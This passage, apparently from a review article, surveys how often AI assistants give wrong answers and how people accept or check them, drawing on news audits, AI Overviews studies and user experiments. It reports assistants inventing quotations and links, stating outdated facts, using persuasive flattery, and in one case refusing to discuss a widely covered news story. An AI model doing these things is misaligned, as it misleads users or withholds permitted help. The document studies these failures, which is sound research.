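In the one direct comparison, letting Qwen 3.5 reason first cut its loss from 30 points to 11. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost 2.3 points or less on the Wikipedia pages. The problem seems to occur only when the collection dates are close to the date in the question, since swapping collection dates from months later made little difference. Oh and colleagues say that their figures are not estimates of error rates in live systems. The arrangement they tested could occur if, for example, software saved the current page yesterday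 and fetched an old copy from a mirror site today.

### Recording what has been replaced

If models respond well to a stated end date, storing one with every document is an obvious remedy. Several systems take a similar approach. *VersionRAG* (2025) matches the version of a document to the version the question is about. *ContextNest* (2026) keeps archived versions out of search results. *post-graph-rag* (2026) stores validity intervals for facts and marks superseded ones without deleting them, so it can still answer questions about the past. It treats a fact as valid at all times if the text gives no dates for it.

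That default is risky when records are incomplete. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, had four models check answers that cited technical standards for the internet. Each model saw the cited standard and a newer one, and had to notice if the newer one had replaced it. With a correct record of replacements, they caught at least 47 of 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half the entries, so that the record listed 24 replaced standards as still in force:

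| Outdated citations caught, out of 24 | No record | Record with the entry missing | Same record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

All four models did better with no record than with an incomplete one. With the warning, every model except Gemma caught most of the cases it had missed because of the incomplete record, but false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 standards that a newer document had amended but not replaced, compared with none when it relied on the record.

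Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, helped little. Gemini then caught 6 of the 24, and Gemma still caught none.

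## How often deployed assistants make these errors

In most of the tests described so far, researchers chose the documents given to the model. An audit tests a product people already use by asking it questions and grading the replies, so it covers the search tool and the developer's instructions as well as the model. But audits rarely show why an answer was wrong, and few distinguish between unsupported inferences, gap filling and outdated answers.

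### News questions in 18 countries

One of the largest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The broadcasters used the free versions in May and June 2025, and began each prompt by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

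Journalists then graded more than 3,000 answers, including some to local questions, without knowing which assistant had written each one. They called an inaccuracy significant if it could materially mislead a reader, and used similar standards for other problems. Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant problem, and 81% had at least one problem of any size. The most common significant problems were poor sourcing (31%), inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

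| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Direct quotations (share of answers with any) | Opinion given as fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 11% | 6% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 11% | 8% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 4% | 6% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 20% | 6% |

Without Gemini, the sourcing figure falls from 31% to 18%. Gemini often wrote phrases such as "according to Radio France" and then linked to another outlet or to nothing. The EBU suspects that the request to use a particular broadcaster prompted this, and ordinary users seldom make such a request. The four assistants differed much less on accuracy, with significant problems in 18–22% of each one's answers.

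### The three errors in the news audit

The EBU describes outdated information as one of the most common accuracy problems but doesn't count it separately. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. ChatGPT also called Olaf Scholz the chancellor of Germany and Jens Stoltenberg the head of NATO after both had left office.

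Some of these answers misreported a current page, and others relied on an outdated one. Copilot told a BBC journalist that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", citing an article from 2006. Answers about stories that were still changing generally had the most problems. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

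Gap filling is easiest to see in quotations, because a journalist can compare the words with the source. Of the 1,053 answers containing direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. When the BBC asked why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike, Perplexity apparently made up two quotations and altered a third. It changed a union leader's statement that her members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts" to "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". Assistants also invented web addresses, some on the broadcasters' own sites.

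The closest category to unsupported inference is opinion given as fact, which was a significant problem in 6% of answers. For example, Copilot repeated the White House's explanation of its tariffs as though nobody disputed it. The category leaves out many other unsupported inferences. For example, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. This is the same mistake as deciding that an item doesn't exist because it is missing from a Minecraft wiki.

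ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about 11%. But researchers had examined only 29 of them in detail, and had found an effect in 25 of those, or 86%. The EBU gives this as an example of missing context, so its accuracy figure may leave out even clear unsupported inferences.

### Fewer refusals

The assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with about 3% in an earlier BBC audit. The EBU links the low rate to over-confidence, meaning that assistants answer even when they lack good information and seldom express doubt. For example, two NASA astronauts had spent nine months on a mission planned for eight days. When two broadcasters asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that it had happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film.

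Most of these questions had well-documented answers, so a low refusal rate isn't a fault in itself. In one clearly unhelpful refusal, Copilot would not discuss a Norwegian abuse case that the national broadcaster had covered widely. The refusal rate also leaves out partial abstention, such as giving a death toll but calling it provisional.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, measured a similar change. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, chatbots declined to answer 31% of NewsGuard's questions about false news stories in August 2024 and none a year later. The share of replies that repeated the falsehood rose from 18% to 35% over the same period. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports NewsGuard's view that giving up caution has had a real downside.

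Accurate answers may also have become more common. If every answer not counted as false was accurate, the same figures show a rise in accurate answers from 51% to 65% of all replies. But among the questions that the chatbots answered, the share of false answers also rose, from about 26% to 35%.

Audits also disagree about whether declining to answer is a failure. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Such a failure rate combines refusals and false answers, although the two affect readers very differently.

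### Two rounds of BBC tests

The BBC had tested the same four assistants in December 2024, so the EBU could compare its results over about six months:

| Significant problem | December 2024 (362 answers) | May–June 2025 (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Missing context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion given as fact | 12% | 3% |

The overall improvement is too large to be due to chance, but with so few answers, the six-point improvement in accuracy could be. The BBC also used paid versions of three assistants in the first round and free versions of all four in the second, which may hide some of the progress. But the second set of questions had to be ready earlier, so it probably included fewer developing stories, which are the hardest, and this may exaggerate the progress.

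### How far to trust the 45%

The 45% figure is a poor estimate of how often assistants are wrong, because it includes answers that were true but badly sourced and answers that left out useful background. The 20% figure for accuracy problems is closer, but it comes only from news questions, and the results for the Myanmar earthquake and the World Cup show that the rate depends heavily on which questions are asked.

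The graders also had an interest in the result, because they worked for news organisations that may lose readers to AI assistants. One participant, CBC/Radio-Canada, was suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names kept graders from favouring one product, but they could still have graded all of them too harshly. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems ranged from 8% at one broadcaster to 40% at another, which may reflect differences in strictness as well as in language. However, many of the published errors are as easy to check as whether Francis was still pope.

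The models are now old (ChatGPT's free version then ran on GPT-4o, and Gemini's on Gemini 2.5 Flash), but newer products still make factual errors. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. When Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90% failed.

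The EBU's 20% leaves out minor errors, so the difference between it and that 36% does not show that assistants got worse. The raw counts in the EBU's report show that about 48% of answers had at least a minor inaccuracy. Even this figure is only loosely comparable with the 36%, because the questions and assistants were different.

Error rates can be much higher on narrow tasks. Fortune (2025) reports a test in which the Tow Center at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools an extract from a news article and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools were wrong more than 60% of the time overall, with rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, and were generally bad at declining to answer. Few people use an assistant this way, so the test is better evidence that assistants fill gaps in references with invented details than of how often their ordinary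 answers contain errors.

### Chatbots against search engines

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the American public broadcaster NPR, examines whether people would have been better informed without the assistant, which an error rate alone doesn't show. The chatbots compared favourably. NPR worked with NewsGuard on 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote one neutral question ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). In July 2026 they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access.

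On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, all six replied that the premise was wrong and that Russia had shelled it. This result is encouraging because false premises caused many failures in the older models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested without web access.

NPR then compared the chatbots with four search engines, counting only cases where the user would have seen no challenge to the false story. A search failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but when Bing showed a summary, it usually failed to debunk the story.

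A search engine could pass with one accurate link among many false ones, and this lenient standard makes the chatbots' lead more impressive. But the test covered only 15 stories, and NPR checked only the main point of each reply, so a chatbot that rejected the false story could still pass after inventing a detail about it.

Some replies also put the caution where a reader might miss it. Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it, and mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph. NPR did not count such replies as debunking. Google objected that many of the replies counted as failures gave useful context and links, and that the questions were unlike normal searches.

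### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews appear above the ordinary search results, so people may read one without having decided to use AI. Three audits of this one product in 2026 produced very different figures:

| Audit | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oumi, February | Wrong answers to short factual questions | 9% |
| Oumi, February | Correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support | 56% |
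| Xu and colleagues, March–April | Claims that the cited pages did not support | 11% |
| Xu and colleagues, March–April | Overviews with at least one such claim | 58% |
| Agnoli and colleagues, September | Cited statements about health that the cited pages did not support | about 43% |

The start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on the SimpleQA questions for The New York Times' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). Accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, after Google introduced a newer model. But the share of correct answers whose links didn't fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%, so answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% of the total to about 40%.

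Google replied that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't reflect what people search for. The Decoder adds that SimpleQA's questions are unusually hard, because at least one model had failed each of them during screening. The error rate on ordinary searches may therefore be below 9%.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used real searches instead. They entered 55,393 trending queries over 40 days and received an overview for 13.7% of all queries, but for 64.7% of those worded as questions. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages that the overview cited. No page mentioned the claim in 7.0% of cases, a page contradicted it in 2.7%, and the pages disagreed in 1.4%. Although only about 11% of claims were unsupported, 58% of overviews had at least one because each overview contains about 13 claims.

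The 11% figure may be too high. Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from social media, and the rate would fall to about 5% if those pages supported every claim they might have supported. Their software also read some weather pages hours or days after Google had used them, so it marked as wrong some forecasts that had probably been right at the time.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations for which doctors have written marking guides. After correcting for their software's mistakes, they estimated that the cited pages supported 57% of the checkable statements (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%). Of all statements, 21% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included advice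 to keep the child awake, which was not in any of the cited pages.

Health was the best category in Xu and colleagues' audit, with 95% of claims supported, so the subject can't explain the difference between the two studies. Agnoli and colleagues point to their longer, more complex questions and stricter software. The method of checking probably matters too. Xu and colleagues checked small single claims against every page the overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues checked whole statements against only the pages attached to them. Under the second method, one unsupported detail can make a whole statement fail, and a true statement fails if it has the wrong link.

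Neither result measures factual accuracy. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews using the doctors' marking guides, and found no relationship between how well an overview's sources supported it and how accurate and complete it was. Overviews without citations scored about as well as the rest. The model that wrote the overviews may have produced many of them from memory and added links afterwards, though the study can't establish this.

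Most of the accuracy points the overviews lost were for missing content, not false statements. But for 2,065 of the questions, the doctors had named at least one specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the overviews for those questions made such a claim. An example is advice to check a patient's blood every two weeks when the drug could become toxic within days. Of the 861 overviews checked more broadly for false information, 93% passed. Errors are evidently easier to find when an expert has specified what to look for.

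### Developers' own figures

Only a developer can sample its users' conversations at scale, so developers are in the best position to measure errors in everyday use. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 launch in August 2025, gives these rates for real ChatGPT requests:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
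| GPT-5 with reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

The 20.6% for GPT-4o is close to the EBU's result for ChatGPT, which ran on the same model and had significant accuracy problems in about a fifth of its answers. The questions and graders were different, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but the similar results make it less likely that the journalists graded too harshly.

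These rates are approximate because OpenAI's grader, a language model with web access, agreed with human assessors 75% of the time, according to the marketing site Elite Content Marketer.

Progress from one release to the next is also hard to follow. AIgazine reports that a later OpenAI document put incorrect claims at 0.8% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, and answers with a major error at 5.8%. The same document gives 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 with reasoning, but the earlier chart gives 4.5% and 4.8%. For the same model, one measure fell by three-quarters while the other rose by half, so OpenAI must have changed the test. Only comparisons within a single document are safe, and in the later one GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5 on both measures.

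Some later figures give only relative improvements. Jay Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. Nobody can work out how many remain without a starting rate. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists one test, based on cases that users had flagged. Those cases contain only errors that somebody noticed, and they are harder than typical requests.

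OpenAI has a method that could give a more useful figure for how often factual errors occur in ordinary use, although these errors are harder to grade. To forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break its content rules, OpenAI sampled past ChatGPT conversations and had the new model rewrite the last reply in each. Its estimates were as precise as 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies.

### Which errors the audits count

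Of these errors, audits measure gap filling most accurately, particularly when the model invents a quotation or web address that a grader can look up. The EBU's figure of 12% for quotations is a fairly direct measure. Xu and colleagues could not find 7.0% of claims in any cited page, but this figure is a less direct measure because it includes inferences and true facts that the model remembered as well as inventions.

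Some unsupported inferences are counted among the claims that pass. Xu and colleagues accepted 4.4% of claims on only broad or inferred support. One was that the 2026 Oscars ceremony would end at about 10:30 p.m., but the source gave that time for the 2025 ceremony. If all these claims were errors, the share of unsupported claims would rise from 11.0% to 15.4%. The EBU's figure for opinion given as fact covers only one type of inference.

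None of these audits gives a separate rate for outdated answers, though the EBU includes them in its general accuracy figure. An audit that compares an overview with its cited pages will miss an outdated fact copied correctly from an old page. The clearest example in the New York Times article came from a user rather than from Oumi's test. He asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and got an overview stating that there were no credible reports of his death, above a link to a news story about it.

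To measure outdated answers, graders would need to record whether each wrong answer had once been right and, if so, when it stopped being right. The EBU's journalists already judged every answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so recording this would have added only one question to their form.

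## Experiments on whether people accept or check wrong answers

A wrong answer does harm only when somebody uses it. To measure how often people use wrong answers, experimenters deliberately give participants incorrect answers and record whether they accept or check them.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies and treats scepticism, verification and reliance as separate steps. For example, a museum visitor who reads "parking costs £5" might doubt the figure, look it up on the museum's website, and then decide whether to drive. One step need not lead to the next. The visitor may doubt the price but be too busy to check it, check it on a page with the same mistake, or take the bus without checking anything.

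All 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined doubt. If a warning makes people follow fewer wrong answers, a study that measures only reliance can't show whether they became suspicious, found the errors or started ignoring all the assistant's answers, including the right ones.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Access to an AI model makes people much less likely to decline to answer a question. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time because people seldom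 write about such details online.

In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. People who could ask the model declined only 6% and 3%. The next three experiments also recorded how many answers were correct, and tested whether money made people more careful:

| Experiment | Declined: no AI | Declined: with AI | Correct: no AI | Correct: with AI |
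|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no payment for accuracy | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, with payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, with payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, AI answer always shown, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, AI answer always shown, with payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The remaining answers were wrong. In experiment 3 without payment, they made up 40% of answers from people without AI and 87% from people with it. The share of correct answers also fell with AI, so some participants must have given up an answer that they knew or could have guessed. Average confidence rose with AI, from about 30 out of 100 to 76 in experiment 2 without payment.

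A right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and declining to answer earned and lost nothing. This matches a penalty of 1 in Kalai and colleagues' scoring scheme. At those rates, participants with AI in experiment 3 would have lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without it.

Paying participants for accuracy helped a little. In experiment 3, those paid for accuracy consulted the model on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those who were not, and they overrode its answers more often. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI access affects people's willingness to use their own judgement rather than their ability to use it.

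These participants had no way of knowing that the model was nearly always wrong, and it makes sense to follow an assistant that is usually right, so it would be unfair to call them careless. They also weren't paid, so they lost nothing by giving a wrong answer. The results do show that little in the wrong answers themselves deterred people from accepting them. The researchers didn't record whether anyone checked other sources, so the experiments measure only how far people relied on the model.

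Step 3.5 Flash was also deliberately chosen as a poor source. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were often right on five of the six questions, but all three failed on the sixth, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy.

### Learning that an assistant is unreliable

People who use the same assistant repeatedly might learn how far to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. In the first, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a particular answer. In the first four discussions, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. After each discussion, students gave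 a final answer and saw the correct one.

In the fifth discussion, the model always disagreed with the student on a question the student had been unsure about. Students switched to its answer 95% of the time if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The researchers would have expected about 40% to switch by chance, given how unsure the students were.

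The students who switched after four wrong answers had noticed the errors. When asked to rate how often the assistant had said incorrect things, on a scale from 1 to 7, the group with the always-wrong assistant averaged 5.6 and the group with the always-right one averaged 3.0. They doubted the assistant but often followed it anyway, so a survey about trust would have predicted their behaviour poorly.

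Over the first four discussions, the share of participants who gave in when the always-wrong assistant disagreed with them fell from 56% to 35%. Participants gave in less often on questions where they had felt confident.

This learning depended on seeing the correct answers. Across their experiments, Jones and colleagues report that with feedback, people followed a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so four bad conversations taught people nothing useful. (The 21% is lower than the 61% above probably because later experiments ended on a question that participants felt sure about.)

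People also could not tell a true argument from a false one. In the first experiment's final discussions, the model persuaded people 82% of the time when it argued for a false answer and 76% of the time when it argued for a true one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Someone who gets the wrong museum opening hours from an assistant discovers the error when she finds the doors locked, but someone who reads a summary that turns a correlation into a cause may never learn that it is wrong. If these results hold outside the laboratory, people will probably learn to distrust the opening hours an assistant gives them sooner than its summaries, even if the summaries are less accurate.

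GPT-4.5's role in this study was to persuade people, unlike that of an assistant that has simply made a mistake. Jones and colleagues regard their figures as an upper estimate. Even so, people followed the model more readily than they followed other people in the same role (83% against 65% in the fourth experiment).

### Who checks, and whether it works

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used a browser extension to record whether participants looked anything up, whereas most studies of verification rely on participants' own reports. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. A button beside each answer opened a Google search.

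Most participants checked either all six answers or none. For every question, 82 people (41%) opened at least one ordinary web page, meaning one that wasn't another chatbot or an AI summary. Another 63 (32%) opened none for any question, and 54 checked some answers but not others.

There was no detectable difference in how often people checked the chatbot's right and wrong answers. People who generally trusted chatbots more checked less. Checking therefore seems to be mainly a habit rather than a response to something suspicious in the answer. This affects the product in the first section, because an average acceptance rate combines a large group who accept nearly every wrong answer with another group who check everything.

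Checking often failed, too. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened more ordinary web pages were no more likely to find the right answer. This was partly because Yazan and colleagues had picked questions on which search results conflict. For example, they asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The chatbot answered the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is a common answer to a different question. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat. Someone who searched would have found the same confusion that had misled the chatbot.

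Checking a claim can make people more likely to believe it when it is false. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which people searched online to judge whether news stories were true. Searching made them 18–22% more likely to rate a false or misleading story as true.

The 41% is probably higher than it would be in everyday use. Participants knew the extension was recording them, earned a small bonus for accuracy, and had a search button on every page.

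### What people do with a draft

Real tasks give people more to check than a single fact. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted errors in GPT-4's replies and gave 77 people three tasks, with 15 minutes for each attempt:

- **Summarising a 700-word science article.** The researchers had slipped in eleven false details. In one, sneezing flushed out "cells" instead of "particulates".
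- **Planning a trip to Copenhagen.** There were twenty false details, such as wrong admission prices and attractions that weren't in the city.
- **Ranking 15 items for survival on the moon or in a desert.** The model gave a wrong order and defended it with plausible reasons.

For the first two tasks, the measure of over-reliance was simple:

**over-reliance = planted errors left in the participant's final text ÷ planted errors in total**

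Someone whose summary contained four of the eleven false details would score 36%. For the ranking task, Liu and colleagues compared each person's performance with and without the model.

They then looked for behaviour that went with high or low scores. In the trip task, people who relied heavily on the model pasted text five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at once. More careful participants pasted one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted. They also tended to read the task closely before asking the model anything, and one said he had a rough outline in mind first.

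Nine people in the ranking task showed another pattern, in which they paused for a long time, asked the model a question and then accepted its answer. They seem to have doubted it, but they checked with the model itself, which the researchers had instructed to stand by its errors. Asking an assistant "are you sure?" is a weak check if the assistant is likely to defend its answer.

These patterns come from small groups and don't show that pasting less would make anyone more accurate. The set-up also encouraged reliance, since the researchers told participants to use the model and said participants might get less pay if they didn't take part seriously.

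### Shopping and medical advice

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) tested people choosing products with either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on a language model. Those using the language model finished sooner, used fewer queries and enjoyed the task more. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the model's information was reliable, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. Blanchard and colleagues point out that people were satisfied with the tool even when it led them to worse decisions. A high satisfaction score is therefore weak evidence that users are spotting errors.

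People can also answer wrongly when the model would have been right. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2026 trial in which Bean, Payne and colleagues planted no errors and had 1,298 members of the public work through ten medical scenarios. Some participants had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use.

| | Models on their own | People using the models |
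|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right kind of care | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group. Something went wrong between the model's knowledge and the person's decision, and it wasn't mainly that people accepted false answers. They may have left out a symptom, for instance, or passed over the right suggestion. A model's error rate on a test can therefore greatly understate how often its users get things wrong. The product in the first section also omits this problem, since it includes only wrong answers that people accept, not right answers that they miss.

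All three models are now old. A better model might prompt users for missing symptoms, but a higher score on medical questions wouldn't by itself close this kind of gap.

### Friendly chatbots

Conversational language makes wrong answers more believable. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person asked it one question and got a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people found the more conversational answers more credible. This held even for extreme claims, such as that ginger is more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

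Yazan and colleagues found something similar with a milder change. Their warm chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one but opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. When the answer was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. If half of people agreed with the neutral version, about two-thirds would agree with the warm one. The estimate is imprecise, and the warm style had no clear effect on how many of those questions people got right.

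Jones and colleagues' transcripts point the same way. Of the persuasive strategies they looked at, flattery had the strongest association with success.

Being pleasant doesn't always have this effect. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and a chatbot that mixed right answers with invented ones. People with a polite chatbot were less easily misled. Politeness differs from warmth, since a polite sentence need not include praise or emojis. But nobody has yet tested the two side by side, so it would be premature to tell developers that a colder assistant is safer.

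### Do warnings make people check?

The easiest remedy is a line under the chat window saying that the assistant can make mistakes, but the evidence that it works is weak. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, described by Blanchard and colleagues, medical students used ChatGPT to make diagnoses, and a warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how often they took its advice.

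In another study in the review, Spearing and colleagues warned people that AI was an unreliable source. The warning lowered their general trust in AI, but particular false claims written by AI influenced their reasoning as much as before. The students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment had also read a notice that the advisor "may not always be correct", and most of them still gave in to an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row.

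A warning worked better in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), an experiment with 419 people. Those who saw it rated invented content as less accurate, whether the inventions were small or large, and their ratings of genuine content didn't change significantly. The warning may have worked better because participants were judging how accurate each text was, so a reminder about invented content was directly useful, whereas someone trying to diagnose a patient or plan a trip has other things to think about.

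Liao and Sundar showed some participants a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. They gave others a button that searched for evidence behind the answer, and clicking it was optional for some and required for the rest. The icon alone did not reduce trust, but clicking the button did. Nearly half of the participants clicked the button when it was optional.

That is a good argument for a button, with two reservations. People who chose to click may already have been more sceptical, so results from the optional version probably overstate the button's effect. Participants with the button also didn't have to find a reliable source and understand it, which is the hard part of verification. Yazan and colleagues' participants had to do that themselves, and it didn't improve their answers.

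### Sources and explanations

In a large 2025 experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on the assistant's answers, whether right or wrong, and ask fewer follow-up questions. People relied less on wrong answers when the assistant linked to sources or when its explanation contained contradictions. Blanchard and colleagues consider this experiment the clearest evidence on the subject.

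Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation makes it feel complete. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 111 inexperienced medical students correct explanations, misleading ones or none. The misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, but the correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy. The students' confidence also didn't reliably show which of their answers were wrong.

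In a maze-solving study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, also in the review, explanations could reduce over-reliance, possibly because a person can check a route by tracing it through the maze. A reader can't check an explanation such as "museums of this size usually charge £5" in the same way.

People may not open the sources that a chatbot links to. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot gave links with its answers, but those links made up only 1% of the ordinary pages that participants visited. Even participants who checked every answer nearly always started their own search. If that is typical, a link may affect trust mainly by being there, whether or not the page supports the claim. The audits of Google's AI Overviews showed that the page often doesn't.

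### Hedges, highlights and known weaknesses

Remedies that mark the specific answers, or parts of answers, that are likely to be wrong are more promising than a general warning, which applies equally to every answer.

One way to help people spot wrong answers is to match the model's wording to its internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in a study that Blanchard and colleagues summarise, found that people normally misjudge which questions a model can answer correctly. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording of the model's explanations reflected its internal confidence. This works only if that confidence indicates whether an answer is right, which it often doesn't for outdated answers.

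Hedging alone does not fully prevent people from accepting wrong answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested medical answers that opened with phrases like "I'm not sure, but…" and let participants search the web. According to Yazan and colleagues, those who searched agreed blindly less often and were more accurate, but overall accuracy was still lower than among people who had no AI.

A second approach is to highlight words or figures for which the model's confidence is low. In the product-search study, highlighting helped people spot incorrect information substantially more often and make better decisions. It would suit a reply like the one about the museum, where it could mark "£5" without marking the closing time. It would be less useful for catching "entry is free", because the model's confidence may be high for every word of a claim that overstates its source.

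Telling people where a model tends to fail also seems to help. Cabrera and colleagues (2023) gave people descriptions of an AI system's typical mistakes in three kinds of task. The descriptions helped them find errors and rely on the system more appropriately. For example, a museum could warn visitors that its assistant often gets seasonal hours wrong. The developer has to know about such mistakes first, and the description can go out of date when the model changes.

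The most direct approach is to tell people when there is no information. Kaate and colleagues (2025) studied this with personas, which are invented customer profiles that product researchers can question as if they were real people. When the researchers asked questions that the underlying data couldn't answer, the persona filled the gap with a made-up reply. Blanchard and colleagues count an explicit statement that no data exists among the cues that have changed what people do, but they doubt that a company's assistant would volunteer one. Giving such a statement reliably also requires the model to detect that it has no data, and a model that could do so wouldn't need to make up a reply.

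### The cost of distrusting right answers

A remedy that makes people reject wrong answers may make them reject right ones too. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) measured both effects. Its 400 participants solved logic problems from a law-school entrance exam and estimated numbers from pictures, with advice from a language model. One group saw a permanent disclaimer, another saw uncertain words highlighted, and a third got advice that implied the answer without stating it.

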